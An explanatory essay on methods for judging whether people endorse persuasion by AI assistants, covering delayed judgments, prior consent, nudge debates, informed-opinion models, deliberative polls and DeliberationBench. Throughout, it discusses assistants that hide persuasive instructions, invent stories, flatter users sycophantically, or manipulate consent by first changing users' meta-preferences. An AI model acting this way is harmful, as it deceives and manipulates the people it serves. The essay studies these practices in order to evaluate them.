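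Finally, there is no principled way to choose the length of the delay. Two days may be long enough for Dana's feelings about the nurse to fade, but the city won't have built anything. Five years would show her how the buses work out, but by then she may have changed jobs, had children or moved away. If she disapproves after two days, approves after a year and disapproves again after five, we can't tell from the dates which answer to believe. Researchers should at least choose the delay in advance, so that they can't keep asking until they get the answer they want, and explain what they expect to change in that time.

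### Separating time from information

A better experiment would vary the delay and the information independently, and would include people who wait just as long but were not influenced. The researchers would randomly assign people like Dana to discuss either the bus tax with a persuasive assistant or cooking with a neutral one. They would ask half of each group about the tax immediately and the other half a month later. Half of the people in each of these four groups would read a balanced briefing before answering, which makes eight groups in total. Each person would answer only once after the conversation.

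The averages below are invented. Everyone starts at about 50.

| Conversation | Immediately | Immediately, with briefing | A month later | A month later, with briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, about the tax | 70 | 61 | 66 | 60 |
| Neutral, about cooking | 50 | 51 | 56 | 57 |
| Difference | 20 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The assistant's effect halved over the month, from 20 points to 10. Average support in the persuasion group fell only from 70 to 66, but support in the cooking group rose from 50 to 56, perhaps because of the public campaign. Without the cooking group for comparison, the persuasion would appear to have lasted. The briefing halved the effect on the first day, so in this example a few minutes of reading could have given people much of what they gained over the month.

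These ratings measure how long the effect lasts, so the researchers would also need to ask about endorsement. They could tell everyone in the persuasive groups about the instruction, then ask them separately whether they approve of their present view and of how the assistant argued. The cooking groups would rate their own conversation at the same points. If their ratings also fell over the month, people probably just rate AI conversations less generously as time passes, which BITE could not check.

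If approval falls after a month, the cause could still be either cooler emotion or forgetting. To separate them, the researchers could let a random half of the people in the delayed groups reread their transcript before answering. If those people's approval returned to its first-day level, forgetting would likely explain the drop. If it stayed lower, cooler emotion would be more plausible. However, rereading the nurse's story might also revive the original feeling.

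Consequences are the hardest to vary, because researchers can't randomly decide whether a city builds bus lines. But they could vary the outcomes of small investments. An assistant would give everyone the same advice about the same gamble, chance would determine who gained and who lost, and the researchers would cover the losses. Any difference in how the winners and losers judged the advice would directly measure outcome bias.

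## Would people have agreed to the influence in advance?

People who gain or lose by following advice judge it after it has affected them. Hypothetical prior consent is about whether they would have agreed to the influence beforehand. The table distinguishes this from three similar things researchers could ask Dana about.

| What the researchers want to know | Question for Dana |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical prior consent | "Would you have talked to this assistant if we had told you it would argue for the bus tax?" |
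| Actual consent | "This assistant will argue for the bus tax. Do you want to talk to it now?" |
| Approval of a general technique | "Is it acceptable for companies to run assistants that argue for one side?" |
| Predicted approval afterwards | "If it changed your mind, do you think you would be glad?" |

Dana might think companies should be free to run such assistants but not want to talk to one herself. She might also refuse the conversation even if she expected to be glad of it afterward. Only actual consent gives the company permission, so if nobody asked her, the company influenced her without permission even if she would have said yes.

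The hypothetical question is also hard to put to the right person. If researchers ask Dana beforehand, they tip her off, which changes the conversation they wanted to study. If they ask her afterwards, she has to imagine an earlier self whose views she may misremember, like the students who forgot they had ever supported busing. Researchers therefore usually describe the technique to similar people who haven't experienced it. This shows how many of them would agree, but not whether Dana would.

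The method is appealing because the influence hasn't yet affected the person judging it. Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, approves of her new values now, but she would have refused them if the dean had asked her a week earlier. However, people's earlier judgments can also be wrong. Someone with a prejudice might refuse a conversation that would correct it.

### Better off, as judged by which self?

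Economists and lawyers have argued about a similar standard for nudges, which are reminders, warnings, defaults and other ways to steer people's choices without taking any options away. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that they wanted to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", but they did not specify whether people should judge before or after the nudge.

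Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, finds two meanings in *Nudge*'s phrase "better off, as judged by themselves". One is what people would choose if they had full information, perfect reasoning and complete self-control. Sugden objects that this assumes every error-prone human has a rational agent with stable preferences inside, which psychology gives us no reason to believe. Even people who make no errors might choose whichever food a cafeteria displays first. In his example, Bill has eaten a high-fat diet for years and believes he eats sensibly. An expert may be right that Bill should eat less fat, but that is the expert's judgment and not Bill's.

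The phrase could also refer to people who admit that they fail to do what they want. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests couldn't stop eating, and they thanked him. Sugden agrees that such people want the nudge, but doubts that they are common. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight, why she chooses cake over fruit. She might say she can't resist it, which would suggest that she wants help. But she might equally give an answer that doesn't suggest this, such as that she loves cake and doesn't want to live to a great age, or that her fat grandparents lived long lives.

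Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that many people do want help. Luke wants to take his heart medication but forgets, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders. Ted wants to quit smoking and manages it because he can't bear the pictures on the packet. Both would presumably have agreed in advance. Sunstein accepts that other cases are harder. Mary would like a cheap or an expensive health plan equally well, whichever she was enrolled in automatically, so her approval can't show which default to choose. Jonathan enjoys making calls while driving until a vivid warning changes his mind, and then he can't imagine why anyone would do it, so his approval depends on whether we ask before or after the warning. In such cases, Sunstein thinks we also have to ask what is good for people, although a nudge they end up disliking would still fail the test.

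Sugden (2017) replied in *Better off, as judged by themselves* that Sunstein treated people's judgments after a nudge as more stable than they are. In Sunstein's example, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasizes what he would lose without it. Sugden points out that just before the operation, Thomas might read a website that emphasizes the risks and wish he had refused. His judgment depends on how the options are presented, so it can't determine how to present them.

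Whether Dana would consent in advance may also depend on how the assistant is described to her. She might agree to talk to an assistant that "explains the benefits of the bus tax" but refuse one that "a company has instructed to change your mind", even though both descriptions fit the same assistant. If she has never thought about such assistants, she may not have a settled answer.

### Which techniques do people say they would accept?

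Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013) came close to asking for prior consent in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*. They had 2,775 people in the United States and Canada imagine choosing between two employers or two credit card companies, only one of which ran a program to help people make better decisions. Some participants read about a program that worked on conscious thought, such as a cafeteria that displayed nutritional information, while others read about one that worked subconsciously, such as a cafeteria that made candy and chips less convenient to reach. They then rated on a nine-point scale how the program would affect their choice of employer or credit card company.

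People were more favorable to the conscious program for decisions about eating, shopping, exercise and investing, but not for productivity at work. This analysis excluded everyone who misunderstood how their program was supposed to work, including half of those who read about a subconscious one. When Felsen and colleagues included them, the difference for eating was no longer significant. *Public Acceptability in the UK and USA of Nudging to Reduce Obesity* adds that the study had no control group, so we can't tell whether people liked the mention of conscious thought or disliked the mention of subconscious processes.

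Other studies also find that people prefer influence they can see. In *Whom Do We Trust on Social Policy Interventions?* (2018), 689 Americans and 978 Britons judged transparent, genuine nudges more ethical and plausible than opaque, fictitious ones. But people's judgment of a technique also depends on its purpose. *Impact on nudge acceptability judgements of framing and consultation* notes that people are usually happier with a default that saves for their retirement than with one that adds a carbon charge to their plane tickets. A survey about default options in general would miss this difference.

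Approving of a policy is also different from wanting it applied to oneself. Sunstein cites surveys from several countries in which strong majorities support nudges toward healthy living. Sugden replies that people may think the nudges are good for others and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. Gold, Lin and colleagues therefore asked people about interventions aimed at their own behavior in *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2020). They varied how transparent the intervention was, who had designed it and what argument people heard for its effectiveness.

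People were least willing to accept interventions in their personal finances, according to Queen Mary University of London's *People more likely to accept nudges if they know how they work*. Magda Osman, one of the researchers, speculates that people broadly agree on what is unhealthy, whereas the right financial decision depends on a person's attitude to risk. Dana's vote is like a financial decision in that reasonable people disagree about the tax. Her approval of cigarette warnings would therefore be weak evidence that she'd accept an assistant that argues for the tax.

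### Wishes about how one's preferences change

People can also have general wishes about how others may influence them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these preference-change preferences and distinguishes them from meta-preferences, which are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. Dana may want to care more about people who depend on buses, which is a meta-preference. She may also not want a company to make her care by inventing a nurse, which is a preference-change preference. The assistant could satisfy the first preference while violating the second.

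These wishes could serve as standing instructions. Dana might tell every assistant she uses that it may show her evidence against her views but must not flatter her or hide who is paying for it. Then she wouldn't have to consider each technique separately.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest that recommender systems could ask users for permission before changing their preferences. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. Preventing all change would be a mistake, because people welcome some changes. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them.

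A system can only ask for this permission if it can predict how its recommendations will change someone. Ashton and Franklin point out that a system might also manipulate the answer by first changing a user's meta-preferences so that the user then permits the change. Dana's assistant might spend a month praising people who are open to being persuaded, then ask whether she'd like to hear the case for the tax. She would consent before hearing the case, but after the assistant had begun to influence her.

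### Disapproving of a chatbot and still being persuaded

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade. The table shows how much each of these two differences changed people's ratings on seven-point scales.

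| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US, UK) | AI instead of a human (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18, −0.23 | +0.02, −0.03 |
| Acceptability | −0.50, −0.57 | −0.58, −0.55 |
| Threat to freedom | +0.87, +0.79 | +0.19, +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42, +0.56 | +0.38, +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38, +0.40 | +0.55, +0.48 |

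People found outreach less acceptable when it used AI, but they were no less willing to take part. The effect of persuasion on willingness was also too small to be statistically significant in the United States. Average willingness was already below the midpoint of the scale in both countries, which may have left little room for it to fall. The willingness question is the closest of these to hypothetical prior consent, while the acceptability question measures approval of a general technique. A researcher who asked only one of them would get a different impression of how people feel about AI campaigning depending on which one they chose.

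These people only imagined the outreach. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults each talked to a real chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. The experiment randomly assigned people to see no disclosure, a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, or both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal. The label follows the logic of an EU rule that took effect in August 2026.

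| Measure | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Support for penalizing the organization (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

The last three rows are estimates for a person whose initial support was 50. The AI label made almost no difference, probably because 98% of those who saw no label also knew they were talking to an AI. Seeing the instructions halved the persuasive effect and made people more critical of the chatbot and the campaign.

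Even so, people who had read that the chatbot would try to change their opinion moved 6.3 points toward its position, so disapproving of a technique doesn't show that a person has resisted it. In the bookshop experiment, too, most readers picked a sponsored title from the persuasive chatbot despite a warning and labels. But the remaining shift doesn't show that people failed to defend themselves. Some may have disliked the method but considered the evidence and found it convincing, which is a sensible response to a good argument from a biased source.

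People may also judge outreach more harshly when they imagine it than when they experience it. The published effects imply that people in the first study rated the acceptability of persuasive AI outreach at about 3.1 on average in both countries. People in the second study gave a campaign about 4.5 after talking to its chatbot and seeing its instructions. However, the first group imagined an opponent's campaign on an issue they cared about, while the second discussed a randomly chosen policy. The second group had also just been persuaded, so their milder judgment isn't necessarily the better one.

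Very few people refused to talk to the chatbot once they knew its instructions. Ten of those shown the instructions quit before the conversation started, compared with five of those shown only the AI label. This is weak evidence of actual consent, because people could refuse only by abandoning the survey.

### What people can't judge beforehand

People's answers about prior consent depend on how much detail the question gives and which alternatives it presents. In *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, people most often suspected hidden manipulation in research and therapy when they considered the subject in general, but in media and marketing when they considered their own experience. In *Are Default Nudges Deemed Fairer When They Are More Transparent?*, a set of three experiments with 1,915 people, transparency made a default seem fairer when people compared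 two versions side by side.

Researchers could make the question more concrete by showing Dana a transcript of the assistant talking to somebody else. She would then know exactly what she was agreeing to. But she would also have read the arguments and the story about the nurse, so she would no longer be an uninfluenced judge.

Dana may also misjudge how easily she can be influenced. In Verasight's *Few Americans feel more affected by media manipulation than others*, a survey of 1,000 adults in December 2025, 49% said that media manipulation affected them less than others and only 15% said it affected them more. Many people probably underestimate the effect on themselves, although the respondents could all be right if a small minority is extremely easy to manipulate. Dana might agree to a ten-minute conversation because she doesn't imagine that it could move her by 20 points. Researchers should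 therefore tell people how much the technique moved others before asking whether they would accept it.

For some techniques, this information changes what people are agreeing to. The chatbot in the disclosure experiment was about half as persuasive when people knew its instructions, so people who gave fully informed consent just beforehand wouldn't experience the original technique. This is less of a problem for nudges. *Nudgeability* (De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) reviewed the evidence and found that the effects of nudges don't depend on whether they are transparent, so a retirement default, for example, can still work on an employee who knows about it.

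Researchers who study hidden persuasion could ask for consent earlier, without saying exactly when the persuasion will happen or which view it will target. They might tell Dana that her assistant may argue against one of her political views at some point in the next two months. This may still put her on guard, and her consent would be less specific.

Some changes are hard to assess beforehand even with a complete description. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire case, your friends who have already become vampires all say they love it, but they are judging with a vampire's tastes, and you can't know what those are like until you have them. You would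 therefore be refusing a life you don't understand, while your approval after accepting may only show that the change altered your tastes.

Years of confiding in an AI companion might be transformative in this sense, though a ten-minute conversation about a bus tax isn't. Someone who has never confided in an AI may not know what the relationship would be like, or how much they would still value their friends afterwards. They could try it for a month, but by then they would be judging it as someone who had already experienced it.

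### Asking to be influenced later

Prior consent is most convincing when people ask for an influence themselves. For example, some online gambling sites have a "panic button" that lets users lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. Sugden thinks the use of these buttons is a better test of whether people want help with self-control than Sunstein's survey. In that survey, 70% of about 200 people said they had some issue of self-control, but Sugden objects that the question counted even small issues and began by telling people that many others believe they have one. He cites a news report about a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one per 900 users. Some people may have used the button repeatedly, though, and many others may not have needed it.

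An advance commitment like this avoids several problems with hypothetical consent. The gambler actually agrees, so nobody has to guess whether he would. He has felt the temptation before, so he knows what he is protecting himself from and how badly he resists it. The lock works just as well when he knows about it. If he demands his account back at midnight, he is making the objection he expected to make when he pressed the button.

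Dana could make a similar commitment in January by telling her assistant to argue against whichever side she favors in the week before any vote, even if she complains. By October, she supports the bus tax, and the assistant starts arguing against it. If she tells it to stop because she doesn't like hearing that she might be wrong, her January request is a good reason to think she endorses the process. But she may want it to stop because she spent the summer reading both sides and already knows every argument it offers. She didn't foresee that in January, so her earlier request shouldn't override her present one.

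Even when Dana's commitment holds, it covers only what she asked for. She asked for opposing arguments, so she would have no reason to complain if a good one changed her vote. But she could object if the assistant changed it with a made-up cost figure, because she never asked the assistant to deceive her.

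## What would people think if they were better informed?

If Dana learned that a view of hers rested on a made-up cost figure, she would presumably drop the view. An informed counterfactual judgment extends this idea to everything else she doesn't know. Researchers estimate what she would think of the bus tax if she had good information and deliberated carefully, then check whether the assistant moved her toward or away from that view.

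Suppose they estimate that a well-informed Dana would rate her support at 65. She was 15 points below that before the conversation and is 5 points above it now, so the assistant moved her closer. If the estimate is 55, the assistant moved her in the right direction but too far, and she is now 15 points away, up from 5 before the conversation. If it is 40, the assistant moved her in the wrong direction.

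This method doesn't require Dana to remember her old view, know what changed it or notice the hidden instruction. But the researchers have to estimate the opinion of a hypothetical, better-informed Dana.

### The informed self as an adviser

Philosophers first used the idea of a better-informed version of a person to explain what is good for that person. What is good for someone can't just be whatever they want, because people want things by mistake. In an example from an essay co-written by crazy88, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water.

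In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, without anyone telling them what to value. A desire is rational if it survives this process. Dana has already pictured the nurse vividly, so Brandt would presumably want her to picture her tax bill, and whatever else she could have bought with the money, just as vividly.

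Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, turned the informed self into an adviser. On his account, what is good for you is what a fully informed and fully rational version of you would want you to want in your actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveler who longs for a glass of milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

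We should ask what your fully informed self would advise you to do, not just what it would want for itself. Suppose you want to see a film and need to look up when it starts. crazy88's essay points out that your fully informed self would have no wish to look up the time, because it already knows it. But it would still advise you to look it up.

Lonnie is an easy case because he wants the milk as a means to feeling better, and he is wrong about what it will do. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) objects that philosophers who appeal to informed desires often blur the difference between means and ends. True beliefs can correct a desire for a means, but it is much less clear how they could correct a desire for an end. Dana could learn from the right cost figure whether the tax is a cheap way to get nurses to work, but not how much to care whether they get there.

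### Why the informed self may be a stranger

In 1995, Connie Rosati argued that people may have no reason to care what such an adviser wants. Norlin's (1995) review of her article gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if the person herself has none, she may not care that the adviser wants her to be kinder. Somebody who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves it would. Similarly, a Dana who fully understood what a night bus means to every passenger might care about those passengers far more than the real Dana ever will.

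Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser is possible. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of deliberately ignoring them. To appreciate either life fully, an ordinary person must already be a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would need a personality so changeable that the adviser would have no basis for preferring one life over the other. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Her arguments also apply only to full information in the strictest sense. They have much less force if "informed" means knowing what the person is capable of knowing, since Dana would still be recognizably the same person after a balanced briefing and a free weekend.

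David Sobel raised four related objections in 1994, which crazy88's essay summarizes. One is that there are too many possible advisers. People's outlooks change, so the informed version of Dana today may disagree with the informed version of Dana in ten years, and picking one of them seems arbitrary. Two more concern lives that a person can judge only by living them. Living one such life may make the adviser unfit to judge the next, so the adviser would have to live each in turn, with its memory wiped in between, and then recover all the memories at once. Sobel doubted that it could then weigh the lives fairly, or even stay sane. The last objection is that an adviser used to perfection might see an ordinary life the way we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

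Most of these problems concern whole lives and have little to do with a bus tax. The essay also replies more generally that a theory defining a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a method for finding out what someone values only has to be accurate enough to be useful. It discusses whether an advanced AI could work out what people would want if they knew more, and suggests simulating many versions of a person, who started from different times and developed in different ways, and letting them vote and trade. Researchers who study persuasion also need evidence rather than a definition, so they can accept an adviser who is sometimes wrong.

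It is harder to dismiss the problem that different orders of learning may lead to different end points. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, notes that chance often shapes people's values in ordinary life. For example, you meet someone who loves the Stoics and has libertarian friends, you move to Delaware together, and your values change as a result. Full information might not cancel the effect of what a person happened to learn first. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about this book has to decide whether her informed self has read it. If so, her informed self will say that the book opened her eyes. That proves little, because brainwashing could also leave people convinced that they had seen the light.

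Carlsmith concludes that our idealized selves can advise us but have no final authority, so each of us has to decide which of them to listen to. He allows that they may still broadly agree. For example, few of the people he could plausibly become would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake.

To test how much the order of information matters in Dana's city, researchers could give everyone the same two briefings, one on the cost of the tax and one on the people who need the buses, and randomly choose which one each person gets first. If average support ended at 62 in one group and 58 in the other, the researchers could reasonably describe the informed opinion as about 60. If the groups ended at 75 and 45, there would be no single informed opinion for the assistant to move people toward.

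### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

The political scientist Scott Althaus estimates informed opinion without informing anybody. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Ask a sample of people for their views on various policies, collect details such as age, income, education, religion and party, and give them a short quiz about politics.
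2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the probability that a person supports a policy from their quiz score and those details.
3. Raise each person's quiz score to the maximum, leave everything else as it is, and note the new probability.
4. Average the new probabilities and compare the result with actual support.

In an invented example, a survey asks 1,000 residents of Dana's city whether they support the bus tax and quizzes them on the city's budget and transport plans. The only personal detail it records is whether they live near the planned lines.

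| Where they live | Quiz result | Number of people | Support for the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the lines | Passed | 100 | 80% |
| Near the lines | Failed | 300 | 60% |
| Far from the lines | Passed | 300 | 40% |
| Far from the lines | Failed | 300 | 30% |

Of the 1,000 people, 470 say yes, so actual support is 47%. To estimate informed support, the researchers assume that everyone near the lines would answer like the people near the lines who passed, and that everyone far away would answer like the people far away who passed. That gives 320 supporters near the lines (80% of 400) and 240 far from them (40% of 600), or 56% of the city. The estimated effect of information is therefore 9 percentage points.

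Only half of the 400 people who passed support the tax, but the researchers can't just use that figure, because three quarters of the 400 live far from the lines and so don't represent the city. With a dozen personal details instead of one, most groups would contain only a handful of people, so the real method uses a regression model instead of a table.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that people who failed the quiz would think like similar people who passed if they learned the same facts. Suppose the well-informed people near the lines know about transport plans because they already ride the bus. Riding the bus might then explain half of the gap between 60% and 80%, so learning the facts would raise their less-informed neighbors' support only to 70%. Informed support in the city would be 53% instead of 56%. Researchers can't check this with the survey because it had no question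 about riding the bus.

Adding more personal details helps only up to a point. If the model holds nothing about people constant, its estimate isn't specific to Dana. If it holds all her attitudes constant, it assumes that information can't change her mind. Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, using a survey with six knowledge questions. Of those surveyed, 49.4% reported voting to remain. The estimate for a fully informed public was 54.5% in the main model, 55.7% in a model that left out party and union membership, and 51.9% in one that added a measure of authoritarian attitudes. All three models estimate that a fully informed public would be more supportive of remaining, but the increase is two and a half times as large in the second as in the third. Choosing the variables means deciding which parts of a person would stay the same if they were better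 informed, so it raises Rosati's worry about strangers again.

Ahlstrom-Vij also defends quizzes about who holds which office against the objection that they are a poor test of whether someone can judge a policy. He argues that people who know such things tend to know much else about politics, and that scores on even five questions match interviewers' impressions of how well informed a person is.

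In Althaus's American data, full information changed overall support for a policy by an average of 6.5 percentage points. It changed an individual's estimated probability of supporting the policy by 12.8 points, which is larger because people who move in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total. Informed opinion was less conservative on some issues, such as the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on others, such as moral questions and the limits of government.

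Dana's researchers need to know whether she would change her mind, but even the model's individual figures can't show this. The model might raise the probability that she supports the tax from 60% to 80%, but it would do so for everyone with her characteristics, and only some of them would change their minds.

### Informing people and asking them

In a deliberative poll, citizens study and discuss an issue before they answer, so the result doesn't rely on a statistical assumption about what informed people would think. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Organizers have since run more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries.

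In a deliberative poll, researchers inform participants and then measure those same people's opinions, so they don't have to assume that less-informed people would come to think like better-informed ones. But the participants may not become very well informed. Althaus argues that being informed takes habits of thought and a store of political knowledge that affect how people process anything new, and that nobody acquires these in a couple of days. His own method draws on people who have followed politics for years, but researchers who use it have to guess how that knowledge would affect others.

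Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both methods to the same respondents. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion across a range of prominent policy areas. This agreement is some reassurance that neither method is just producing an artifact, though the two could still give different estimates of how opinions would change with more information.

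### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx built *DeliberationBench* on the idea that an AI's influence on people's views should resemble that of a deliberative poll on the same subject. They give three reasons for choosing this standard. People can accept the procedure whatever their politics. Participants hear facts and opposing arguments that they would otherwise miss. They also change their minds mainly "by recognizing reasons they endorse", rather than because something outside their own judgment steers them. This last reason connects the benchmark to endorsement, but it rests on an assumption about what usually happens in deliberative polls.

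The team used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Three covered US politics, including taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting rules. The fourth was about how AI chatbots should behave. Together, the polls covered 65 proposals on 12 topics, such as a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting and whether chatbots should be humanlike.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 4,088 participants to one of the 12 topics and one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. A quarter of the participants were in a control group that talked about travel.

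Participants were asked to treat the model as a discussion partner for exploring their own views, and the models were not told to persuade them. The discussions lasted about ten minutes on average. Afterwards, 44% of those who had discussed a political or chatbot topic said the conversation had changed their views.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in the experiment with the average change in the earlier poll. A positive association means that proposals that gained most in the polls also tended to gain most in the AI conversations.

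| Proposals | People who discussed the topic | People who discussed travel |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | Positive association (p = 0.02) | No clear association (p = 0.46) |
| AI chatbots | Positive association (p = 0.01) | No clear association (p = 0.26) |

The control group matters most for the proposals about chatbots, since using a chatbot could itself change what people think of chatbots. The results suggest that the change came from discussing the topic. However, the control group was a third as large as the other group, so an association there would be easier to miss. A direct test of whether the two associations differ would be stronger evidence than finding that only one is significant.

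The six models influenced people in much the same way. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. Hewitt and colleagues call this result a snapshot, since later models may behave differently. We also can't infer from it how assistants with hidden instructions, like Dana's, would influence people.

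### Similar averages, different spreads

Opinions moved closer together in the polls but not in the AI conversations. The table shows the changes in points on the 0–10 scale.

| Measure of disagreement | Change in the polls | Change in the AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 for US politics, +0.10 for chatbots |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 (p = 0.02) | +0.03 (p = 0.71) |

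Opinions were more spread out after the conversations than before, and this increase was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). Answering the same questions twice might spread opinions out a little, even when people have only talked about travel in between. So it is safer to conclude that the AI conversations failed to bring people's opinions closer together than that they pushed them further apart.

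Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason. People in a deliberative poll have to listen to others who disagree, whereas a chatbot may tell supporters and opponents what each would like to hear. The experiment didn't test this explanation, which is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. The association with the polls remained when they looked at each party separately, or at people with similar starting opinions. If the chatbots had only echoed people's views, we would not expect opponents of a proposal to move the way deliberating citizens did.

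An invented example shows how averages can agree while the spread does not. Five people start with these views on a proposal:

| Person | Before | After a deliberative poll | After an AI conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 6.5 | 8 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The AI matches the poll on average, since both columns show a gain of one point, but it moved A in the opposite direction. The poll moved her from 3 to 5, and the AI moved her from 3 to 2. If the poll is a good guide to what A would think when informed, the AI took her further from that view.

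### What a match leaves open

Person A's case shows why matching averages can't establish that any individual endorses their own change. The polls and the experiment also had different participants, so nobody knows what a given participant in the experiment would have thought after deliberating. And the experimenters asked participants whether their views had changed, but not whether they were glad about the change.

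A correlation doesn't even guarantee that average support moves in the same direction on each proposal. Suppose support for three proposals shifted by +1, 0 and −1 in the polls and by +1.5, +1 and +0.5 in AI conversations. The two sets of shifts are perfectly correlated, yet the AI raised support for the third proposal, which lost support among deliberating citizens. The correlation would also stay perfect if the AI's shifts were ten times as large.

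A match with the benchmark also doesn't show how people reached their views. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They recommend also testing whether models leave people with true beliefs and represent different viewpoints fairly. If a deliberative poll in Dana's city raised support for the bus tax, the company's assistant could produce the same increase by citing a nurse it had invented.

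The poll may not be neutral either. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that they can't do this without some point of view. If the briefing leaves out an important cost, an assistant that mentions it will look worse than one that doesn't. The models have probably learned from much of the same expert writing that goes into briefings, so the two could agree partly because they share its blind spots. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. Finally, the comparison assumes that another random sample of citizens would have changed their minds in roughly the same way.

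### A check on models, not a goal for them

These doubts are also why the team doesn't want developers to train models to score well on the benchmark. A model could reach the same average opinions by worse means, or depart from them because it gave people better information than the poll did. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore don't consider a perfect correlation ideal, but they treat a correlation of zero, and especially a negative one, as a reason to investigate. Hewitt and colleagues would worry most about departures that benefit the model's developer.

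They would like developers to run the test on each new model with simulated users first, and recruit real people only if the simulation gives an unusual result. This would make frequent checks affordable, though someone would have to keep holding deliberative polls for comparison with the models.

Training on the benchmark would also undo the main reason for choosing it, which is that nobody has to decide in advance where opinion should go. Once a poll is over, its results are a set of specific changes in opinion, such as more support for one tax and less for another. A developer who rewarded a model for reproducing those changes would be teaching it to steer people toward particular opinions, whether or not they deliberated.

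## Can outsiders judge an influence they did not experience?

A comparison with a deliberative poll can't show how an assistant changed someone's mind. A transcript shows at least part of that, so researchers can give Dana's conversation to an outside assessor. They could ask the assessor:

- which tactics the assistant used, such as appealing to pity with the story about the nurse;
- whether the influence was fair or legitimate;
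- whether Dana would object if she knew about the hidden instruction.

Researchers can check an assessor's prediction of whether Dana would mind the influence by debriefing her and asking. Her answer doesn't test the assessor's view of whether the influence was legitimate, because an assessor can think the assistant cheated and still expect Dana not to mind.

Researchers have mostly asked outsiders to judge tactics. *CogManip* (2026), for example, generated 13,000 short dialogues between 13 AI models and a simulated user. AI judges scored the dialogues for 15 manipulation strategies, and two people independently scored each of 300 selected dialogues.

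Each kind of assessor has different limitations. Lay raters, often students or online workers, resemble ordinary users, so they may miss the same tricks users miss. Experts in persuasion know what to look for but can read only a few transcripts. Language models can read all of them, as in the automated classification of 1.5 million Claude conversations, but a model may share the blind spots of the assistant it is judging.

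None of these assessors has a rating of 70 to defend. The assistant didn't flatter them, and researchers can tell them about the instruction before they start reading. This only partly protects their judgment, because the nurse's story can move them too.

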